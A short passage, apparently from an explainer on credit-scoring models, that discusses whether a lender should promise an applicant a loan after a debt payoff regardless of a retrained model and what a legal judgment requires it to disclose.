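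The lender could also promise Ben the loan if he pays off 1,000 euros within six months, whatever its retrained model would decide. Ben would save 910 euros compared with advice that would still work after a 10% rise in the model's weight on debt, but the lender would risk lending to somebody its new model would refuse. The judgment doesn't require this promise, because it concerns what a company must tell people about a decision it has already made.
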